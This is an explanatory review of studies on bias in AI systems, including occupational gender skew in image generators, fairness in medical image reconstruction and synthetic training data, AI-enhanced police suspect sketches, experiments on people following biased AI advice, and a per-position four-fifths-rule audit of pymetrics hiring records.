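*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial systems from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others. Each model generated one image for each of 75 jobs, except that Amazon's models refused ten requests.

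| Type of job | Men in the pictures | Men in the US workforce | Men in the global workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 93.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| Mixed | 68.3% | 49.8% | 52.8% |
| Female-dominated | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.7% |

Contreras writes that the generators showed too few men in female-dominated jobs, but by these percentages they showed slightly too many. That difference is not statistically significant. Men made up a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce in all three groups of jobs, and the excess was largest in mixed jobs. Like the Stable Diffusion results, this suggests a general tendency to draw too many men.

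The models differed widely. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 47% of its pictures overall, but in 96% of those for male-dominated jobs and 4% of those for female-dominated jobs. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of its pictures for male-dominated jobs and 37.5% for female-dominated jobs, a smaller gap than in the real workforce. The figures for individual models are rough because each group had only about 25 pictures. The labour statistics are also less reliable than official tables, because Contreras had four language models look them up. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, though a human reviewer agreed with 135 of 140 of the software's judgments.

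*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026), by contrast, found no increase in gender bias relative to German labour statistics. The study covered 21,140 pictures of people in 151 occupations, generated by five models from English and German prompts. In technical jobs, four of the five models produced a larger share of women than the workforce contains.

Skin colour was much more skewed. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew white faces in 68% of cases for English prompts and 97% for German ones. DALL-E 3 was the only model below 50% in both languages. Klassert and colleagues did not compare these figures with the ethnic make-up of the German workforce, so it is unclear how far the pictures differ from it.

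### Why the baseline matters

The size of the bias an audit finds can depend heavily on its baseline, as Gupta and Brown's pictures of cleaners show. US statistics have no single category for cleaners. Women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and the researchers used an average of 46% as their baseline. Women appeared in 8% to 20% of the models' pictures. At 20%, the shortfall is 9 percentage points compared with janitors, 26 with the average, 30 with an even split and 69 with maids and housekeepers.

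Comparing the pictures with workforce data shows whether they match the people who do the job now, and comparing them with an even split shows whether both sexes appear equally often. None of these three audits compared a model's output with its training pictures, so they can't show whether the model exaggerates imbalances in those pictures. A model can greatly underrepresent a group relative to the workforce while matching the proportions in its training pictures exactly.

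The measured bias also depends on the comparison data. In male-dominated jobs, Contreras found that men were overrepresented by 12 percentage points relative to US data and 8 points relative to global data.

Differences in design probably explain part of the conflict with the German result. Klassert and colleagues could match their 151 occupations only roughly to the official categories, and they compared broad sectors, where opposite gaps in different jobs can cancel out, as in the Bocconi hiring study. A quarter of their German prompts used an explicitly feminine job title, such as *Buchhalterin* for a female accountant. They excluded these prompts from one of their bias scores, but if the workforce comparison includes them, the prompts raise women's share regardless of what the model draws by default.

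These audits show that a generator can fill in missing details in a skewed way, but none of them by itself shows a safety risk. The skew becomes dangerous when someone relies on those details, for example to diagnose a patient or identify a suspect. A brochure with too many male social workers may reinforce a stereotype, but it doesn't decide anyone's treatment, income or liberty. Portraits are also weak evidence about medical image models, which learn from scans and often start from measurements of a real patient.

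### Reconstructing medical scans

A low-dose X-ray exposes the patient to less radiation but produces a noisier image, and a fast MRI scan collects only some of the usual measurements. Reconstruction models fill in what is missing, using patterns learned from other patients' scans. US regulators have cleared more than 80 devices that work this way. If the learned patterns fit one group's anatomy better than another's, diagnoses based on the images could be less accurate for the second group.

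Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, tested three kinds of reconstruction model:

- a U-Net, a network that learns to minimise the average error in each pixel
- a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones
- a diffusion model

The researchers degraded chest X-rays and brain MRI scans to imitate low doses and fast scanning, then had each model restore them. Diagnostic programs trained only on original images analysed the restored ones. In the X-rays, the programs checked for 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. In the MRI scans, they outlined tumours and classified their type and grade.

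Average accuracy hardly changed, even with heavy noise. For X-rays, the researchers measured how reliably the program ranked patients with a finding above patients without it, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect ranking). The average score over the 12 findings varied by 1%. The score fell slightly more for subtle findings, such as from 0.79 to 0.77 for lung lesions.

Bias changed more than accuracy. The researchers measured bias as the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the rate of missed findings and the other in the rate of false alarms. For X-rays, they tested 12 findings with three methods, which gave 36 combinations. Sex bias changed significantly in eight of these and increased in all eight. Chance alone would produce about two significant changes, and there is no reason for them all to go the same way. However, the 36 results come from the same patients, so they are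 not independent.

Age bias changed significantly in 12 combinations, falling in eight of them. The main analysis found no significant change by race, but small groups made those estimates imprecise, and some changes became significant when the researchers excluded the smallest groups. On MRI, no group showed a significant change, but the test set contained only about 100 scans, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate one.

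The median increase in sex bias across all tasks was 24%, but from a low level. With the original images, the average gap was 5 percentage points between the sexes, 7 between races and 17 between age groups. A 24% increase would widen a 5-point gap to 6.2 points. Some individual changes were larger, at around 5 points, which would affect many patients if a whole health system used the model. Still, most of the bias came from the diagnostic programs and was present before any reconstruction.

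The GAN and the diffusion model changed bias slightly less than the simpler U-Net did, with median shifts of about 12% in either direction, compared with 15% for the U-Net. Generating realistic images therefore did not make the bias worse in this experiment.

Wohlrapp and colleagues tried two remedies that retrained only the reconstruction model. The first trained it on every combination of age, sex and race equally often, and the second added a penalty when the diagnostic program's error rates differed between groups. The median increase in sex bias fell from 24% to 11% with the first and 8% with the second. Neither remedy made much difference to the total bias, and the results on MRI were inconsistent. The researchers recommend correcting the diagnostic program first.

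The experiment used simulated noise and had programs make the diagnoses. Radiologists might notice a suspicious reconstruction that a program accepts, or they might trust a clean image too much.

### Why image-quality scores miss this

Developers usually judge a reconstruction by comparing it with the original, pixel by pixel. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

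PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(highest possible pixel value² ÷ average squared error)

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller average error across the whole image, so an error in empty background counts as much as an error of the same size in a tumour. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a pea, would lower the PSNR of a brain scan by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% increase in the average squared error. The calculation shows that such an error could go unnoticed in the score, but not how often reconstruction models make one.

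The score can also give a false alarm. In the X-ray experiment, PSNR fell by 9% as the noise increased, although the programs' accuracy stayed almost the same.

A single average also doesn't show which patients the errors affect, and even separate scores for men and women may not reveal a bias. Suppose a model blurs faint shadows in every lung, and early tumours look fainter in women's scans because breast tissue overlaps the lungs. Both sexes could have the same PSNR while the diagnostic program misses more of the women's tumours. A hospital can detect this only by running the diagnostic program on the reconstructed images and comparing error rates by group.

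Few developers test reconstructions against a medical judgment. Of the 263 brain MRI studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, only 18 recorded both an image-quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. Mai and colleagues also warn that models may add plausible tissue that does not exist in the patient.

### Generating pictures of underrepresented patients

Diagnostic programs often perform worse for groups that appear rarely in their training data. In one widely used collection of skin photographs, fewer than 13% show the two darkest skin types. Psoriasis often looks greyish or violet on dark skin and salmon pink on light skin, so a program trained mostly on images of light skin may not recognise it on dark skin. Data balancing is meant to correct this by adding more examples from underrepresented groups to the training data. When real examples are scarce, researchers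 can generate synthetic ones.

An ordinary generator learns from the same unbalanced collection, so its pictures of rare groups may be poor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, changed a diffusion model's training in three ways. They showed it rare combinations of disease and group more often, rewarded variety between classes, and had physicians choose which of two pictures better showed the disease. The model then learned to produce pictures more like the ones the physicians chose. For dementia, these were brain scans with visible shrinkage rather than scans that merely looked realistic.

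The table shows results for a program that distinguished five skin diseases. The first two measures compare groups with different skin tones, and lower values are better.

| Training pictures | Gap in selection rates | Gap in detection rates | Subgroup performance score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 18.22 | 7.56 | 5.11 |
| With ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures | 25.04 | 8.19 | 3.76 |
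| With FairDiffusion pictures | 8.13 | 4.52 | 11.16 |
| With FairGen pictures | 4.51 | 2.70 | 15.47 |

Adding images from an ordinary generator to the training data made the diagnostic program less fair than using real images alone. This is direct evidence that a generator can pass on an imbalance and make it worse. FairGen's images narrowed both gaps, but Li and colleagues also reweighted the program's training examples, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

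FairGen's headline result, a 95.9% improvement in fairness for skin images, is easy to misread because it appears to average the relative changes in four measures. The subgroup performance score rose by 203%, while the three gap measures fell by 42% to 75%. The overall improvement was 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain MRI. The MRI figure has less support than an average of four measures suggests, because two of them differ by exactly 1.00 for six of the seven methods compared and so probably measure almost the same thing. On chest X-rays, FairGen had a larger gap in detection rates than ordinary Stable Diffusion.

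In a blinded review, experts chose between a real and a generated image, picking whichever better showed the features of the disease. They preferred the generated image in 85% of comparisons for skin, 55% for chest X-rays and 25% for brain MRI. The result for skin is encouraging, but it may also mean that the generated images show more typical cases than the real ones do. A program trained on such images could miss unusual cases.

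### Combinations missing from the data

Balancing each group separately may still leave out people who belong to several. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) used 62,094 training X-rays in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Many combinations had no examples of certain diseases, and showing the model existing images more often can't fill that gap.

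CompDiff represents age, sex and race separately and then combines them. To generate an image of an Asian woman over 80, it uses what it has learned from other Asian patients, other women and other people over 80. The researchers tested this by removing 16 such combinations from the training data, eight at a time. For all 16, CompDiff's images were statistically closer to real ones than those of two other generators.

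Two radiologists then rated images of the missing combinations without knowing each image's source. On a scale from 1 to 5 for realism, real X-rays scored 4.92, CompDiff 4.17, FairDiffusion 4.13 and RoentGen-v2 2.36. CompDiff led FairDiffusion more clearly on how well the images matched the requested medical findings.

CompDiff's images also improved diagnosis modestly compared with RoentGen-v2's. The researchers trained programs first on synthetic X-rays from one of the two generators, then on real ones. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the programs detected a collapsed lung in 70.7% of cases with CompDiff and 67.6% with RoentGen-v2. In a separate collection of X-rays, the figures were 42.6% and 39.8%. Results usually improved for the groups that had fared worst, too. But these results compare two generators, so they don't show that synthetic images are better than none. Mixing real and synthetic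 images in training gave no consistent advantage.

Synthetic patients may also help auditors test a diagnostic program on rare groups. For the nine rarest combinations, estimates of the program's accuracy score were off by an average of 0.074 when based on the small set of real test images, and by 0.023 when based on CompDiff's images. For the nine most common, real images were better, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038. The researchers tested only one diagnostic program, and they recommend using synthetic patients alongside real ones.

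Generated images could cause wrong diagnoses and make tests of diagnostic programs unreliable. Li and colleagues warn that plausible images can contain altered anatomy, unsupported signs of disease or misleading clues about a group. If a generator draws a disease in Black patients as it usually looks in White patients, a program trained on those images can learn the wrong signs, and a test with images from the same generator would not reveal the mistake. If the generator's training data has no images of a disease in a particular group, combining what it learned about each separately also can't supply a feature that occurs only when the disease affects that group.

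Generating images until each patient group has the same number does not provide equal information about each group. A thousand X-rays generated from 26 patients' scans contain little more information about that group than the original scans, apart from what the model carries over from other patients. Ibrahim and colleagues note that images labelled by race may differ because of the hospital or scanner, and a generator can copy those differences as if they were traits of the patients. Neither team tested its method on patients in clinical use. If a hospital can collect more real images from the missing group, it should prefer them to generated ones, and it should keep real images for the final test either way.

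### Lifelike suspect images in Goodyear, Arizona

Police in Goodyear, a suburb of Phoenix, used ChatGPT in 2025 to turn two suspect sketches into photorealistic images. According to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*, the first case was an attempted kidnapping in April and the second a shooting in November. Neither image had led to an arrest by December. PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025) cites a law professor who studies AI in policing and knew of no other US department doing this.

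Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* describes how Officer Mike Bonasera, the department's forensic artist, first draws the suspect by hand from a witness's description. Bonasera then has ChatGPT make the drawing lifelike while the witness suggests changes. Before using the method on open cases, he tried it on old sketches of people the police had since identified, and said the results closely resembled those people. Department leaders and the county attorney's office approved the method.

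The department argues mainly that lifelike images attract attention. Bonasera said that if the police post a pencil drawing, "most people are not going to acknowledge it", and that the April image brought in many tips. According to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), the police also say that witnesses approve every image and that the images are used only to generate leads, not to justify an arrest.

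Critics worry that the generator adds biases from its training data and that its realistic faces look more reliable than they are. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, said a court can judge the reliability of a drawing but not of a generated image: "In court, no one knows how the AI works."

None of these accounts includes a measurement of bias in the images. The occupation audits give a reason to check for it, because a pencil sketch can leave skin tone, hair colour and age uncertain, and the generator has to fill them in. But those audits used written descriptions, not sketches, so they can't show how the Goodyear images might be biased. A witness can correct an obvious mistake, but a vivid image might also change what the witness remembers.

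The number of tips that an AI-generated image of a suspect brings in doesn't show whether the image is reliable. If the generator makes the suspect's skin darker or lighter than the witness saw, more people may call about the wrong person. Even without an arrest, a tip can harm an innocent person by bringing the police to their door.

The department could test the method by running each of its old sketches through ChatGPT many times. People who don't know the case could then rate the skin tone, age and sex of each result, and the department could compare their ratings with photographs of the person the police identified. A consistent shift in the ratings for one group would point to bias. Bonasera draws at most about seven sketches in a typical year, so a reliable test would need sketches from several departments.

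## Experiments with people who receive biased advice

People who review a biased model's advice can reduce the number of errors without making them fairer. Suppose a triage model wrongly assigns ESI 3 to 12 of every 100 women and 4 of every 100 men who need ESI 2. If nurses correct half of the errors in each group, 6 women and 2 men still wait too long, so a woman's risk is still three times a man's. Hospitals and employers may nevertheless count on staff to catch a biased model's errors, and EU law requires human oversight of some systems. To find out how often people reject biased advice, researchers compare their decisions with and without it.

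### Medical help or the police

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police in each case. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

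The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers used about 2,000 short training examples to make one version much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. A second version had no such bias. One group of participants received no advice. Each of the other four groups saw advice from one of the two versions, either as an instruction to call for police or medical help, or as a flag that appeared only when the model detected a risk of violence. Each group had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts.

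The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value above 1 means participants called the police more often for that group of men than for the comparison group.

| Participants and caller | No advice | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
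| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias without advice, but both did when they received biased instructions. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against this effect. If clinicians called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they did so for about 51% of African-American men.

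The results without advice do not prove that the participants were free of prejudice. The summaries stated the man's race outright, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias. Adam and colleagues note that a name, an accent or a picture might have produced more bias.

### Why flags had less influence than instructions

The form of the advice strongly affected whether people followed it. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When the same model only raised a flag, the odds ratio was 0.87, which was not a significant effect. For non-experts, the odds ratios were 3.82 and 0.99.

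There is clear evidence that flags also reduced the disparity between groups for Muslim men, but the evidence is weaker for African-American men. Among clinicians, the odds ratios for African-American men (1.54 and 1.12) have widely overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

An instruction names an action, which a busy person can accept without thinking about the call, whereas a flag only warns of a risk and leaves the person to decide whether the man is likely to turn violent. Adam and colleagues suggest that flags left participants enough room to use their own judgment, but they did not test this explanation. The groups also received different amounts of advice, since instructions came with every call but participants given flags saw nothing when the model judged a call safe.

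People may also ignore good advice when it is presented as a flag. Flags from the unbiased model had no significant effect on non-experts, and they affected clinicians less than instructions did (an odds ratio of 1.57, versus 2.74 for instructions). Clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones, possibly because the biased model suggested calling the police unreasonably often. A model that flagged the usual number of calls but chose the wrong ones might be harder to detect.

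In triage, the dangerous error may be a missing warning. A system that warns nurses of possible heart attacks could fail to warn about a woman with chest pain, and her nurse would have no advice to question.

### Biased hiring recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested racially biased advice about job applicants. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 US adults from an online panel. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth man was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose both men from one group and one from the other.

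Participants made their first decision without advice. They then received simulated recommendations with no, moderate or severe racial bias. The table shows the estimated results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Advice | Advice favoured White applicants | People chose both White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Neither group favoured | 49% |
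| Moderate bias for White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted severely biased advice only a little, whichever group the advice favoured. In eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, people followed severely biased advice in about 85% of decisions.

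The 90% figure is a share of decisions, not of interviews. Everyone who chose both White applicants also chose one of the others. If 90% of people do this and 10% choose both of the others and one White applicant, White applicants get an interview 95% of the time and the others 55% of the time. The second rate is still only about 58% of the first, far below the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold.

The design gave people little reason to resist the biased advice. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant rejecting a better applicant, and the time limit left about a minute per applicant. People might resist more when the advice favours a clearly weaker applicant.

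Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were sometimes still influenced by them. Their choices hardly changed when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but shifted by 49% on average when equally severe bias went against those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the bias that matched the stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs a separate test.

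Wilson and colleagues also asked some participants to take an Implicit Association Test on race and social status before they chose applicants. These participants selected applicants who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often than those who took the test afterwards. The evidence for this is thin, because task order had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but no direct comparison between orders was significant. The 13% is also an average over all kinds of advice, so it does not show that the test made people better at rejecting biased recommendations. Participants' test scores did not predict their decisions.

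No AI system produced the recommendations during the experiment. The researchers set the moderate bias by running résumés through three of the ranking models that Wilson and Caliskan had found to be biased. They chose the severe bias to test how far people would follow biased advice. Chat models may give much less biased advice. The one model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that favoured White applicants did so by only 2.12 percentage points.

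### Amplifying and reversing stereotypes

People may already hold the bias that a model's advice expresses. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, measured people's gender stereotypes before giving them advice. Across four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose words that fitted their first impression of each person's character. Earlier volunteers had rated how strongly each word was associated with men or women. Even without advice, participants tended to choose "male" words for men and "female" words for women.

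In the first two experiments, the supposed AI advice only highlighted certain words. In the other two, it was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5. The researchers chose which traits each description should express, so the experiments tested the effect of GPT-3.5's prose, not of its biases.

Advice that matched the stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped in all four experiments. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias, so people chose more "male" words for women than for men. Neutral descriptions removed the bias when GPT-3.5 had to use the chosen trait words exactly, but not when it could paraphrase them.

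Allan and colleagues conclude that advice supporting a stereotype spreads more easily than advice against it. In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the supportive advice and 29% of the bias in the opposing advice. But this comparison doesn't account for participants' initial bias. Two equally influential kinds of advice could produce nearly the same gap if participants began with a stereotyped bias equal to 8% of the bias in the advice. If each kind then shifted their choices by 38% of its bias, the final scores would be 46% for supportive advice (38 + 8) and 30% for opposing advice (38 − 8).

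GPT-3.5's descriptions conveyed opposing advice better than highlighted words did, but there was no clear difference for supportive advice. A fluent explanation may therefore help people accept a correction. However, people may hold more firmly to a diagnosis that they can check than to a first impression of a stranger's face, which has no correct answer.

### Errors that continue after the advice stops

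A hospital that discovers a bias can switch the model off, but its staff may already have learned the bias from it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, and a majority of one colour indicated the disease. The supposed AI was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, so its bias concerned one kind of image rather than a group of people.

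In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, and about half of the people received advice from an AI. Those with advice misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images, compared with 6% for the others. When both groups then continued without advice, the previously advised group still misclassified 18% of the 40/60 images, compared with 5% for the other group. The previously advised group also tended to repeat the AI's mistake on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type on which the AI had never given advice.

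A third experiment, with 197 people, found that practising alone first did not protect them from the biased advice. People who started alone misclassified 7% of the 40/60 images, and this rose to 37% once the advice began. Among people who started with advice, the error rate fell from 37% to 33% when it stopped, which was not a significant improvement. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably help either, as about 81% of participants said they had detected some.

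These results show that errors can persist within a session, but not how long they last, because the second phase came straight after the first. The participants were students and members of an online panel who had only just learned the task. A nurse with years of experience may return to old habits faster, but one who trains with a biased triage model may have no earlier habits to return to.

Warnings helped somewhat in a later study with the same task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the first did more to reduce people's errors and their tendency to pick up the AI's bias. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped, but people who received this warning with the advice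 still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

### Physicians who revised their decisions

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, and both actors followed the same script. All the physicians also saw a heart tracing and answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After giving each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 and could change it.

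| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 |

The advice was most useful for triage. Before seeing it, only 12% of the physicians correctly chose to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have asked the patient to return in a week.

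Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved accuracy without adding to bias, but fifty physicians are too few to rule out a moderate difference in the gains. If individual gains had a standard deviation of about 0.8 questions, which is plausible for a four-question test, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points. In that case, the trial could have missed the difference between an 18-point gain for one patient and an 8-point gain for the other. A bias as small as DeepSeek's in the triage audit would be far below what a trial of this size could detect.

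The advice did not remove the existing gap either. The physicians who saw the Black woman were 16 points more accurate than those who saw the other patient before the advice, and 15 points more accurate after it. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, but this trial did not reproduce it. The physicians knew that a researcher was watching, which may have made them more careful. The two patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial cannot separate the effect of race from that of sex.

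This trial does not contradict the experiments with biased advice, because GPT-4's advice was good and did not depend on the patient. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared answer. The trial tested whether physicians accept sound advice equally for both patients, not whether they reject biased advice. The physicians' willingness to change their minds could be dangerous if the advice were wrong. When Goh and colleagues repeated the triage question in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department.

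The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists simulated AI ratings for 50 mammograms. When an AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The errors did not depend on who the patient was.

### Recruiters and bankers

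Working professionals do not always follow advice so closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources or banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant saw 12 pairs of real people who had applied for a small job or loan within the experiment, chose one person from each pair, and earned more if that person performed well. Some participants received advice from a program that used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans. Others received advice from a program that ignored both traits. Both were conventional prediction programs, not language models.

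The professionals followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using. They often overrode both. Even when the program clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either program completely.

Although the professionals only partly followed the advice, it changed whom they favoured. Without advice, they favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory program they favoured men. The fair program did not remove bias by nationality, partly because the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with advice as without it. Human reviewers therefore let through some of the program's bias and added some of their own.

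*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found a better result in everyday work. The study analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could check the list before searching for more candidates themselves, or skip it. The program ranked existing CVs and did not generate text.

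The table divides women's selection rate by men's, so that 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, without human review | 0.70 |
| Contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| All contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who checked the list contacted a fairer mix of candidates than the program recommended, closing about half the gap between the sexes. Most of the improvement came from their own searches after seeing the list. Women remained under-represented among contacted candidates in 74 of 87 job categories.

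The comparison between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it is weaker evidence, because the recruiters chose whether to check it. They often based this choice on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, which may also affect how many women they contact. Their motives are also uncertain. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and sex. Recruiters may instead have valued experience or skills that the program underrated and that were more common among women.

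### What makes human review more effective

The experiments differ so much partly because human review combines two sources of bias. If people adopt the model's answer in a share *a* of cases, regardless of the person's group, and otherwise decide alone, then:

gap in final decisions = *a* × model's gap + (1 − *a*) × people's own gap

Suppose a model favours men by 10 percentage points and recruiters working alone favour women by 4. If the recruiters adopt half of the model's answers, the final decisions favour men by 3 points. If they adopt 20%, the decisions favour women by 1.2 points. This calculation is a simplification, since people may follow advice more readily when it suits their prejudices.

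Experiments with deliberately biased advice help estimate how readily people follow a model. They provide little evidence of how much harm occurs in practice, because that also depends on how biased the real model is. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people adopted moderate bias almost in full. At that rate, a model with a gap of 2 points would produce a gap of about 2 points in the final decisions, not a 90% preference for one group.

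Longer use could change the result in either direction. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people made more errors as they grew used to the advice, even within a single session. At Jobindex, recruiters who checked the list came to contact a more balanced set of candidates over 27 months, perhaps because they learned the program's weaknesses. None of these studies followed clinicians for months as they used a language model whose own advice was biased.

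A hospital can still have the system show the relevant findings and risks instead of an instruction, and tell staff how often the system is wrong. If nurses record their own triage level before seeing the system's output, the hospital can track how often they change it afterward, and for which patients. This would not guarantee independent decisions, since the physicians in the GPT-4 trial also answered first and then revised their answers.

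The hospital should also test the nurses and the model together, using simulated patients and some deliberately wrong advice. If nurses correct 60% of the errors that affect men and 40% of those that affect women, their review is widening the relative gap in errors between the sexes. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 95 wrong recommendations for each sex, divided among enough nurses and mixed with enough ordinary cases that nobody comes to expect the errors.

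## Records from systems in use and what the law requires

To count the people affected by hiring software in real use, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not edit or veto the research.

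The models that pymetrics used were classifiers, not generative models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. It turned down about 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

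### The four-fifths rule in the pymetrics data

A selection process shows adverse impact if it fails the four-fifths rule and the gap between the groups is too large to put down to chance. Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants:

impact ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

The ratio is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. To check for chance, the researchers divide the gap by its standard error, using the two groups' combined rate of 52.5%:

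*z* = (0.60 − 0.45) ÷ √[0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 2.12

A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so this process shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 40 applicants in each group, *z* would be 1.34 and the gap would not be statistically significant.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, pymetrics passed easily. It recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants, which gives impact ratios of 0.91 and 0.90. The company's own researchers had reported a similar result. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and testing the positions separately, with a correction for the number of tests, gave a different picture:

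| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 26% and 15% figures are shares of applications, although the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives them as shares of applicants.

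A pooled figure can hide adverse impact because fair positions dilute the unfair ones. Suppose a vendor screens for ten positions, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants. For each of nine positions, it recommends 60 White and 57 Black applicants. For the tenth, it recommends 60 White and 36 Black applicants. The tenth position has an impact ratio of 0.60, but the pooled rates are 60% and 54.9%, a ratio of 0.92. Stanford HAI gives a different example, in which opposite biases in warehouse and finance jobs cancel out. Dilution probably explains more of the real result than cancellation does, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants.

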